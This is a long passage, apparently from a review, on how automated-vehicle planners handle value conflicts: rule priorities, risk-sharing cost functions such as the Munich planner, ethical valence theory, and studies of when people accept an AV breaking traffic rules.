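Only Rakow and colleagues give affected people a say in which situations to distinguish; participants in Reasonable Crowd judged scenarios that others had chosen. Constant and colleagues suggest learning the strength of preferences from how local people behave, but on East Oltorf Street in Austin that would teach a car to drive past school buses. Censi and colleagues want national regulators to set the priorities between rules, which would require them to define the situations too. Whoever makes the choice should record the reasons, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that selecting a rulebook by situation depends on assumptions that designers need to document.

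Suppose a child is standing at the kerb beside the right lane when the ambulance arrives. An engineer using ScenicRules might have one priority order for sirens and another for children near the road, but no rule for combining them. Ten contexts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations. Keeping the safety-critical group on top would steer the car away from hitting the child, but not from passing very close, because distance from pedestrians belongs to a lower group.

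VODDs have a similar gap. The car could meet the entry conditions of two domains at once, and Rakow and colleagues give no rule for which set of priorities then applies. A designer could make the child a reason to leave the siren domain, but the car might then have to hand over the decision with the ambulance 18 seconds away.

Active inference combines the two contexts more easily, because it can weigh the preferences together. If the emergency is certain, crossing is worth 3 points under the invented values above. With a 100-point penalty for hitting the child, the car crosses whenever the chance of hitting the child is below 3%, which is far too high a risk to accept. A much larger penalty would fix this example, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it. A fixed order with pedestrian safety on top is too cautious, since even a tiny risk to the child would block the manoeuvre unless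 the designer added a threshold like Wongpiromsarn's. A good driver would probably slow down and move over just after passing the child, delaying the ambulance by two or three seconds. A planner can find that option only if it considers enough trajectories, and the car in Constant and colleagues' simulation can only stay or steer.

Unforeseen contexts are harder to handle. For example, the ambulance might stop behind the car with its siren still on because the patient lives in the house next to it. A car with a list of priority orders would keep using whichever one was active, and nothing would indicate that it did not fit. The active inference model would assign very high confidence to an emergency, because it compares only the contexts it already contains. VODDs do better in principle because they specify what must stay true, so the car leaves the domain once traffic is no longer normal.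 But someone has to define "normal traffic" precisely, and a strict definition could make hundreds of cars request help from remote operators at once, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

The car may also get the context wrong, for example if the siren is on a parallel street. ScenicRules takes the context as given, so it doesn't address this error. A VODD requires a level of confidence. If that level were 85% for the siren domain, as it is for one condition in the motorway example, a car with Constant and colleagues' siren cue would wait for a second siren before moving. Waiting is sensible if crossing is dangerous, but not if the right lane is empty and crossing only means driving over some paint. If ignoring a real ambulance is nine times as bad as crossing needlessly, the car should move as soon as the estimated probability of an ambulance exceeds 10%. A child at the kerb makes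 a needless crossing worse and so raises that threshold. Designers therefore can't choose the confidence level for one context without considering which others might be present.

### How often a car may set a value aside

Rakow and colleagues leave open what it means for a car to uphold a value. Agent E cannot force the car to do anything, and the car need not always put E's goals first. They ask how often and in what circumstances the car may disregard these goals before people should see it as misaligned. As a practical approximation, they suggest patterns that a designer can check, such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled.

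A quota like this suits emissions, where the total matters and a clean trip can make up for a dirty one. It does not suit making way for ambulances, because making way for nine does not justify blocking the tenth. The reason for a failure matters more than the failure rate. If one car fails to make way for 5 ambulances in 100 because a child was beside the road each time, and another fails just as often because its passenger was in a hurry, only the second is misaligned.

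Rates can still reveal problems that an investigator would probably miss by looking at one case at a time. A car might have a decent reason every time it passes a cyclist a little too closely to save its passenger a few seconds. But if it puts the passenger's time ahead of the cyclist's comfort in 990 of 1,000 such conflicts, it is hardly upholding that comfort as a value, and a whole fleet would make the same group of people uncomfortable every day.

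The rate should cover only situations in which the value conflicted with another value or rule. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 ambulances with their sirens on. It can make way legally for 950 of them and always does, but it blocks 40 of the 50 that it could let through only by crossing a solid line. It has made way 96% of the time, but only 20% of the time when doing so meant breaking a rule. To calculate the second figure, a company would need a record of every conflict and of which value was overridden. Rakow and colleagues' design includes a database of conflicts, but it is meant for new and unresolved ones. The database would also have to include conflicts that the car settled easily, since a value that is always overridden may never cause the car any difficulty.

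## How planners from Munich and Paris share risk between road users

A self-driving car that passes between a cyclist and a truck can keep closer to one or the other. Moving towards the truck makes the cyclist safer but the car's passengers less safe, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Both positions may be legal, so someone has to decide how much risk each person should bear. Two research groups have written software that makes this choice explicitly. A team at the Technical University of Munich calculates a risk for every road user and weighs these risks against each other throughout the drive. The AV Ethics Project in Paris ranks people's claims to safety and, in its original version, uses the ranking only when the car cannot avoid doing harm.

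### How the Munich planner calculates risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, $R = p \times H$. The planner generates many possible trajectories and, for each one, calculates the risk to every road user. It picks one trajectory and plans again a tenth of a second later. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the method in more detail.

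A neural network predicts where each road user will be over the next two seconds, with a margin of uncertainty around each position. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability that the car will collide with each road user. For each one, it keeps only the highest risk at any point on the trajectory.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury, which the team estimated from American crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. Suppose road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$, and $u$ is their speed relative to each other, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their paths. The change for A is then

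$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. For the same change in speed, the model also assigns more harm to people who are not inside a vehicle. It leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

### Four principles in one cost function

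The planner scores the risks of a trajectory with a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

Here $n$ is the number of road users and each $w$ is a weight. The other terms express four ethical principles:

- $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum R_i$ is the average risk. Minimising it is the utilitarian choice, which the team calls the Bayes principle.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users, so it penalises inequality.
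- $J_M = (\max H_i)^\gamma$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. It follows the "maximin" idea, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of protecting the worst-off. The exponent $\gamma$ brings it into a similar range to the other terms.
- $J_R = \sum r_i R_i$ reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger. Each $r_i$ lies between 0 and just under 1.

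For example, a pedestrian with $r_i = 0.4$ counts for 60% as much as anyone else in the average risk. Because $r_i$ never reaches 1, the planner has no incentive to increase anyone's risk as a punishment.

Geisslinger uses a simple choice between two options to show why average risk alone is not enough. The probabilities are far higher than on a real road. Suppose the two people involved are a cyclist and the AV's passenger:

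| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 50% × 1.0 = 0.5 | 50% × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 50% × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Inequality, $J_E$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Greatest harm, $J_M$ (with $\gamma = 1$) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cost with weights 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Trajectory A has the lower total risk, but it exposes the cyclist to a 50% chance of the worst possible harm and the passenger to none. Trajectory B protects the worst-off person better but has a slightly higher total risk. With the weights in the last row, which Geisslinger took from a survey, the planner chooses B. It would choose A only if average risk had a weight of at least 0.89. The other principles also give bad results when used alone. If the planner used only equality, it would choose certain, extreme harm to both people over a 10% chance of slight harm to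 one of them.

The planner also has a cap, the maximum acceptable risk. It rejects trajectories above the cap if there is a valid one below it. It weighs risk against comfort and progress when choosing among valid trajectories, but if none is valid, it considers only risk. In one simulation, a car behind a slow scooter on a country road overtook despite heavy oncoming traffic. With the same planner and a cap of one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter. The planner still counts risks below the cap, whereas Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks treat risks below their thresholds as zero, so it prefers the safer of two acceptable trajectories that are otherwise equal.

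### Who gained and who lost in 2,000 scenarios

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the AV, so the team left out the responsibility term.

Geisslinger's thesis compares the combined planner, using the survey weights, with five others. A selfish planner minimised only the AV's risk, and a standard planner had no risk terms. The other three each used a single principle. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions. The figures for people in other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the AV minus the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

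| Planner | AV | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Even the selfish planner nearly halved the total harm, because avoiding crashes to protect the AV also protects the people it would have hit. The combined planner improves on the selfish one mostly by changing who gets hurt. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 56%, while harm in the AV rose by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the AV, but in his figures harm in other vehicles also rose, by 34%, and made up about two-thirds of the added harm. Ford's principles would forbid any manoeuvre that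 helped a cyclist by breaching the duty of care to another driver.

The results give little support to combining several principles. Minimising average risk alone did almost as well as the combination for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall. Minimising the greatest possible harm, the principle meant to protect the worst-off, did nearly as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it disregards how likely each harm is. But one severe collision can add almost 1 to these totals, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

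The cap made a larger difference. A cap of one in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00. A cap ten times stricter raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, where other vehicles never react, so a car that slows down can cause a crash.

### Claims, valences and moral profiles

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, start from people's claims instead of a sum of risks. In their ethical valence theory, every road user has a claim that the car should not harm them, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to favour them. A moral profile then settles conflicts between the car's passengers and everyone else. Two examples are:

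- **Risk-averse altruism:** protect the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism:** protect the passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

The team calculates harm by multiplying a person's change in speed by a constant that reflects how vulnerable they are. A risk counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds a set threshold, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for people in a head-on crash.

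In the simulation, an AV can only hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the AV's passengers the lowest. The choices depend on the speed:

| Moral profile | At 15 m/s (54 km/h) | At 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting them. The car hits the pedestrian because the model assumes that this collision does not slow the car. The egoistic profile switches to protecting the people outside the car, because the pedestrian and the people in the oncoming car also face severe harm. At the lower speed, the harm from hitting the wall or the pedestrian stays below the limits, so the altruistic profile protects others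 and the egoistic profile protects the passengers.

The names could therefore mislead a buyer or a regulator. The "altruistic" car hits the pedestrian at the speed where the pedestrian is more likely to die. The choice also switches at a fixed limit, so a slightly higher approach speed can change who gets hurt. A planner that uses a weighted sum of harms can also switch, but only where the weighted harms are about equal. Evans and colleagues call their work a "what if" study and recommend neither profile.

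Their later chapter, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), extends the theory to ordinary driving. The penalty for getting close to a person now depends on that person's valence, so the car leaves more room for someone with a stronger claim. For unavoidable collisions, designers can choose to minimise the largest expected harm, the total expected harm, or a score that penalises uneven harm. These options resemble Munich's principles, but here the largest harm takes probability into account. This is probably an improvement, since Munich's version did badly when used alone, but the chapter does not test it.

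*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also argues that AVs need more than reactive ethical choices in rare, high-risk situations. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, to control such risks in city traffic.

### What the German ethics commission allows

In the Paris simulation, a person's valence depends partly on age. Young pedestrians rank highest and adult vehicle passengers lowest, partly because players of the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young. The German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines forbid "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that valences could instead depend on the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, or on how vulnerable that type is.

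The commission also put people before animals and property. It ruled out offsetting lives against each other or sacrificing bystanders, but accepted balancing risks. Geisslinger explains the distinction by noting that nobody knows who the victims will be when the software is programmed, so programming it to reduce the expected number of injuries does not sacrifice a particular person. On his reading, such software is justifiable if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent.

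The Munich planner does not meet that condition if "the same extent" is taken literally. Compared with the standard planner, it reduced harm by 81% for vulnerable road users and by 23% for people in the AV. A more reasonable condition would be that nobody is worse off. In the simulation, the planner met that condition for each group compared with the standard planner, but not compared with the selfish one.

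Under European Union rules from 2022, a fully automated car also may not prioritise protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside. A selfish planner would clearly break this rule. Threshold egoism probably would too, because it favours the passengers until someone else faces severe harm.

### Where the weights come from

A common objection to such planners is that nothing justifies their weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in 2022 as an example and left the real values to public agreement. The later survey was a first attempt to find those values. Following Rawls's "veil of ignorance", respondents chose between two ways of distributing risk without knowing which person they would be. In one question, both options carried the same total risk. The first gave one person an 80% chance of moderate harm and left the other safe. The second gave one person a 70%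 chance of lesser harm and the other a 20% chance of the worst harm.

After Geisslinger excluded people who had answered too fast, 247 participants remained, mostly young men from Germany. Their mean weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for the greatest harm and 0.12 for equality. For 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the principles describe how these people think about risk, but the participants disagreed about the weights. They split almost evenly on a question that set total risk against the greatest harm. Geisslinger calls the averages a compromise rather than a consensus.

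The weights may also mean something different on the road than in the survey. Participants compared collision probabilities of tens of per cent, whereas the planner mostly deals with tiny ones. The greatest-harm term ignores probability, so it would dominate the others if the planner did not shrink it with the exponent $\gamma$, which the survey did not use. A participant who gave this principle a third of the weight has therefore not agreed to its influence on a real drive.

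A planner could avoid weights by ranking road users and reducing their risks in that order, as one system described in the 2025 reinforcement learning paper does. But the ranking also needs a justification, and it has the same problem with tiny risks as a strict rulebook. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a companion thesis to Geisslinger's, lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. Geisslinger suggests that regulators could instead test cars in scenarios where the principles favour different trajectories. In some of his scenarios, the trajectories favoured by two principles were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. Such tests would show how a car distributes risk without requiring the company to publish its code, but someone would still have to decide which distributions are acceptable.

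### Uncertain harm and the rider with a helmet

Both planners need to estimate injuries before a crash, but a car cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. The Munich model accounts only for uncertainty about how other road users will move, not for errors in detecting them. In the simulations, the AV had the lowest calculated risks of any group but suffered the most actual harm, mainly because it also hit fixed objects and road edges.

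Evans and colleagues reply that harm is only one input to their decisions, alongside valences. This is a weak defence, because their profiles switch from protecting one person to protecting another when estimated harm crosses a limit. The Munich team's reply is better. Its model relies on broad physical relationships, for example that a faster impact does more harm and a pedestrian is more exposed than someone in a car. These hold even when the exact figures are wrong, so they can justify leaving a cyclist more room, but not choosing between two similar injuries.

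Accurate estimates would cause a different problem. Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the car minimises harm, it hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this gives riders a reason not to wear one. If it spares that rider, it seems to punish the other for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest leaving helmets out of the decision, or using research on public opinion to decide how they count. Leaving them out, as the Munich model already does, is the better solution, because a penalty for wearing a helmet would discourage people from wearing one even if the public supported it.

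A less obvious form of the problem can arise with heavier vehicles. The model predicts less harm to their occupants, which can lead the planner to direct risk towards them, so someone who bought a heavy car for its protection loses part of that benefit. This is easier to defend than penalising someone for wearing a helmet, because a heavy car, unlike a helmet, endangers other people. The Munich design therefore assigns drivers of motor vehicles a small share of responsibility that grows with the vehicle's mass.

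*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners meant to distribute risk fairly still calculate it only from the AV's perspective. An AV may already have planned to brake for a turn, for example, while the cyclist behind it does not know this. The paper presents a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives, and finds that the calculated risks generally differ between them. The car drives more cautiously when others would find its planned actions hard to predict. This could help with a gap in the Munich planner, which treats the AV's own plan as known and does not account for what others expect the AV to do.

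### Judging responsibility in a tenth of a second

The Munich planner assigns responsibility by calculating the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's legal area, perhaps because the cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the planner holds the cyclist responsible and gives that risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair to people who follow the rules, and that it discourages pedestrians from stepping in front of AVs on the assumption that they will always stop. The second argument is doubtful, since hardly anyone would know that the planner weights risks this way.

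The main objection is that a car cannot determine why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The car would treat this pedestrian the same as a careless one. It may also treat a driver as at fault for swerving to avoid a vehicle outside the range of the car's sensors. The team replies that software must work with the information it has, and that the discount never reduces the weight of a person's risk to zero. The team has not set values for different violations and could not test the principle in its simulations.

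Dutch law makes it nearly impossible to blame a child under 14 for a collision with a car, but a planner that ignores age would discount a seven-year-old's risk as much as an adult's. Designers could avoid this by setting the discount to zero for all pedestrians, which would also protect the person fleeing an attacker.

Speed is less of an obstacle. On a single laptop core, the prototype needed about 0.3 milliseconds per trajectory to assess responsibility and 1.3 to assess risk, plus about 22 milliseconds in each cycle to calculate the legal areas. With 100 trajectories, a full plan would take nearly 0.4 seconds, about four times the limit for a car that replans every tenth of a second. But the team wrote the prototype in Python and did not optimise it, and the trajectories can be processed in parallel.

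### Whether the car is a moral agent

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans and colleagues argue that software like their own does not make a car a moral agent. They say a computer manipulates symbols and numbers without understanding what these refer to, so it cannot grasp what dignity or fairness means. They add that people learn to deliberate about such values through education, history and social life, which no set of numerical parameters can capture. They conclude that a car can act in ways that matter morally, but that it makes no moral decisions and is not responsible for its actions.

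They still think the car needs ethical constraints, because it acts without waiting for a command. They compare it to a coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve, and gives coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no opinion about age or gender, yet people would rightly call the result discriminatory. They distinguish two kinds of ethics. "Structural" ethics covers how companies design and run the machines, including transparency, accountability and privacy. "Tactical" ethics covers what a machine does when it cannot satisfy everyone's claims. People work out the tactical rules in advance, and the machine only applies them.

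The claim about understanding is controversial, but the conclusion about responsibility does not depend on it. Even if a car understood what a pedestrian was, its designers would still have chosen the weights, the cap and the moral profile. Poszler, by contrast, calls such systems "artificial moral agents", but she also expects companies to program the ethical decisions beforehand. Whether the car counts as an agent makes little practical difference to a planner, but it matters more after a crash, because if the car is not an agent, only its makers can have an excuse.

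The chapter is less convincing about where tactical ethics begins. It says structural ethics is enough for regular driving because a car can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety. But bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that when a car moves closer to a cyclist, a collision becomes more likely and would probably do more harm. The choice of distance therefore distributes risk even if nobody crashes. The chapter's own planner seems to reflect this, since it applies valences to the distance the car keeps from people in ordinary traffic.

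## What people accept as a good reason for breaking a traffic rule

The Munich survey asked people how a car should divide risk, but not when it may break a traffic rule to do so. Other researchers have put that question, more or less directly, to engineers, philosophers, students and the public. Most respondents accept some rule-breaking, but their judgments also depend on information that is unavailable to a planner when it acts, above all how the manoeuvre turns out.

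### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on AVs. Seven were from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from Britain and one from Israel, and their fields ranged from motion planning to ethics and law. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and then showed a video of one situation. An AV taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The road has a solid double yellow line and no passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty.

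The team sorted the answers to the first question into thirteen categories of reasons. Six concern law and society: following regulations, acting in ways others see as fair and courteous, adapting to local customs, treating people equally, protecting the environment, and winning the acceptance of users and the public. Four concern the drive itself: safety, efficiency, comfort, and communication with other road users. The last three are continuous control of the vehicle and two that matter only if the car has a driver on standby: clear requests for that driver to take over, and not relying on the driver to stay alert.

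After watching the video, many experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist, because its makers had programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk. Among those who also said what it should do, only one, the specialist in AV law, said it should stay behind, while at least six thought it should cross the line and pass. They argued that a slow car disrupts traffic and so creates other risks, that cyclists find it stressful to have a car close behind them, and that passengers lose patience with an overly cautious car.

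The experts also drew opposite conclusions from concerns about safety. One favored staying behind the cyclist because overtaking is risky, while another favored overtaking because a queue is risky too. Individual experts also treated some rules as stricter than others. One wanted cars to keep up with traffic even above the speed limit where that was safer, but to obey the rules at roundabouts where local drivers ignore them. Another thought that a car should stop at a red light even with no hazard in sight, but that waiting behind the cyclist beside an empty lane would look "stupid". These views may be consistent, since a red light changes within a minute or two, while the cyclist may be ahead for miles. The experts seem to have weighed the drawbacks of following each rule against the risk of breaking it, but they did not say how.

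Suryana and colleagues turned the answers into three guidelines:

1. The car must always put safety first.
2. Where strict obedience would get in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as safety is fully maintained.
3. Obeying the law is the default, but the car may deviate from it within careful limits when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

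This is much more permissive than Ford's principles or the European expert group's advice, neither of which allows breaking a rule for comfort or efficiency. The interviews are weak evidence for such a large step. Interviewers asked what the car would do in the video, so the experts who said what it should do were volunteering an opinion. Several assumed that a driver could take over and pass the cyclist manually, which is impossible in a robotaxi.

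The second guideline is also hard to apply. Crossing into the oncoming lane always adds some risk, so "fully maintained" must mean that the risk stays below some limit, which the guidelines do not specify. They also do not specify how much delay is enough. If the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h and the cyclist rides at 25, following the cyclist for a kilometre adds 72 seconds to the trip. That delay is unlikely to make anyone miss a meeting, but many drivers would not put up with it.

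One British expert avoided the problem by pointing out that drivers in the United Kingdom may cross such a line to pass a cyclist doing less than 10 mph. If that exception applies, crossing the line breaks no rule and needs no justification. In the video, however, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, so the exception would apply only if the car was doing less than 20 mph.

### What "tracking" human reasons means

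The Delft work is based on the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics feared that a machine might kill the wrong people and leave nobody responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people can control a machine without operating it. One of their conditions for such control is "tracking": the machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A car meets this condition if it slows near a school because its designers, the legislature and local parents all have reason to want this, even if its only passenger is asleep.

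A reason here is a fact that justifies an action, not just anything that motivates someone. The relevant reasons include those of people outside the car. When a car is behind a cyclist, its passenger has a reason to pass, the cyclist has a reason to want plenty of room, and the officials who had the center line painted have a reason to keep cars out of the oncoming lane. A car that treats the line as a hard constraint tracks the officials' reason but not the passenger's.

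Tracking is useful for finding reasons that a design has left out, but less useful when reasons conflict, because a car cannot act on all of them at once. One version of the theory orders reasons by how close they are to the action. The passenger's wish to overtake is close, while the aims of a road authority are distant. The car follows the closest reason unless a more distant value overrides it. This restates the trade-off between norms without resolving it, since designers still have to decide when the rule against crossing the line overrides the passenger's wish to overtake.

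### A supervisor that scores reasons

Members of the same group built a simple version of tracking into software. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor to an ordinary planner. At every step, the supervisor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new trajectory.

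- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road, and falls as it moves further over the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver's score, which stands for impatience, falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

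All the scores fall exponentially. If $t$ is the number of seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, the driver's score after the first ten seconds is

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t-10)}$$

which drops below 0.7 when $t$ reaches about 11.8. The planner normally assigns a very high cost to the oncoming lane. When a low score triggers replanning, it can lower that cost for a while, so that the search finds a path around the cyclist.

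The team tested this in a simulation of one stretch of road with a single cyclist. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, alternately braking and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered replanning after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, passed the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached its goal in 18 seconds. All three scores then went back to 1.

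An investigator could use a record of the scores to see why the car changed its plan, which is an advantage over a single total cost. But the supervisor only raises an alarm. Suryana and colleagues say that it does not resolve conflicts between reasons, and they leave the choice between alternative trajectories to later work. In the test, the decision to cross the line came from lowering one cost in the planner.

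The formulas also measure the reasons poorly. The driver's impatience counts only within 12 metres of the cyclist, so a car that follows at a steady 13 metres keeps all three scores at 1. The supervisor would never act, although the passenger would be just as late. The policymaker's score does not fall below 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres over the line, and it is the same on a straight road as before a blind bend. Oncoming drivers, whom the line mainly protects, have no score, though the planner does try to avoid collisions.

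Following from further back would also address one of the experts' arguments for overtaking, that a car close behind may make the cyclist nervous. The AV can drop back without breaking any rule. The necessity defence does not excuse a driver who had a reasonable lawful alternative, and the same test would be a sensible addition to the supervisor. The delay would then be the only remaining reason to cross.

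### The driver's character, the act and the outcome

Psychological experiments show more directly what makes people accept or condemn a driver's behavior. Several use the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014. According to the model, people judge a situation by combining three things: the character and intentions of the person acting, whether the act follows the rules, and how it turns out. These correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively.

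*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of the model in traffic, with 274 participants who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories and rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). In one story, a parent is late taking a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and either arrives on time or has a minor crash. In the other, a man is driving a cat to an animal hospital. The three factors explained hardly any of the differences in ratings of the cat story, so the school story provides most of the evidence.

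The average ratings in the school story show how character and conduct combine:

| | Speeds up to beat the light | Stops at the light |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

A caring parent who speeds up gets about the same rating as an abusive parent who stops. Good character therefore makes up for some of the violation, but the philosophers still rated the caring parent three points lower for speeding up.

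Cecchini and colleagues then repeated both stories with 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom read them while the rest watched them as animated clips. In a second study, 146 students watched these and three other stories on a 360-degree screen. One of the new stories had a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital when a cow crosses the road, and another had a driver who must yield to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. This table shows how many points each factor added to the average rating, using the students' personal ratings:

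| Participants | Format | Good character | Rule followed | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers (2025) | Text | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 231 ethicists (2026) | Text | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| 226 ethicists (2026) | Video | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 146 students (2026) | 360-degree video | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Among the students, the driver's character had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large, while rule-following and outcome each had an effect of about 0.3. Character mattered in every group, but the effect may have been this large because the bad drivers in the stories were cruel to a child or a dog, which is much worse than running a stop sign. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such vivid portrayals may have overshadowed the driving.

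The results for rule-following are much less stable. Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rules, but philosophers who read the same stories earlier strongly preferred drivers who kept them. The researchers suggest the ethicists may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but they have no firm explanation. Until someone finds one, engineers should not use these ratings to set the weight of a traffic rule.

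In all three studies, participants' leanings towards virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism had no significant effect on how much character, rules and outcomes counted in their ratings, although among the students these leanings did affect how high the personal ratings were overall. If people with rival theories weigh these factors in roughly the same way, designers can program a manoeuvre such as a lane change without first settling which theory is right.

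The experiments provide less evidence about people's reasons for breaking a rule than the word "intentions" suggests. The caring parent and the abusive one are in a hurry for the same reason, so the story tests whether people forgive a nice driver, not whether they accept lateness as a reason. A test of mitigating factors would keep the driver the same and vary the purpose of the trip, for example a birth, a job interview or a football match. The drivers were also all human. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that an AV's braking, acceleration and courtesy could serve as signs of character, but braking gently is hardly comparable to caring about a child.

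### The same manoeuvre by a human and by a machine

Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, compared how much people blame human drivers and AVs. British participants read nine illustrated stories in which a vehicle crosses the centre of the road. Some situations were urgent, such as a pedestrian or a deer stepping out. Others were less urgent, such as a cyclist slowing traffic or a tow truck stopped with its hazard lights on. Half the participants read that the driver was a professional with an impeccable record, and the other half that it was an automated system with an equally good record. The manoeuvre led either to a collision with minor injuries or to a near miss, usually because of something a third person did, such as reversing out of a driveway. Participants rated blame from 0 to 10.

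In the first experiment, with 129 people, the line was broken and crossing it was legal. Participants blamed the AV more than the human in urgent situations, but blamed the two about equally in the others. In the second, with 152 people, the line was solid and crossing it was illegal. Participants blamed the AV more whatever the situation, with average blame of 4.5 for the AV and 3.9 for the human. In the third, with 171 people, the vehicle stayed behind the line instead of crossing it, and either braked or waited. The researchers expected people to blame the AV less for obeying the law, but participants again blamed it more than the human.

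So an AV's makers cannot avoid the extra blame, whether they program it to always obey the rules or to sometimes break them. But the extra blame is fairly small. In the second experiment, the type of driver explained about 3% of the variation in blame, and the outcome explained about 34%. The same illegal crossing received an average blame rating of 5.5 if it ended in a collision and 2.9 if it ended in a near miss. Participants also read what would have happened otherwise, which told them that the crossing had been a mistake in the first case and a success in the second. This probably enlarged the effect of the outcome.

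Participants blamed the vehicle less for a near miss if the situation had been urgent, but urgency did not reduce blame after a collision. The less urgent stories included one in which the vehicle moved over for an ambulance, so the results do not show whether people distinguish between helping an ambulance and saving time behind a cyclist.

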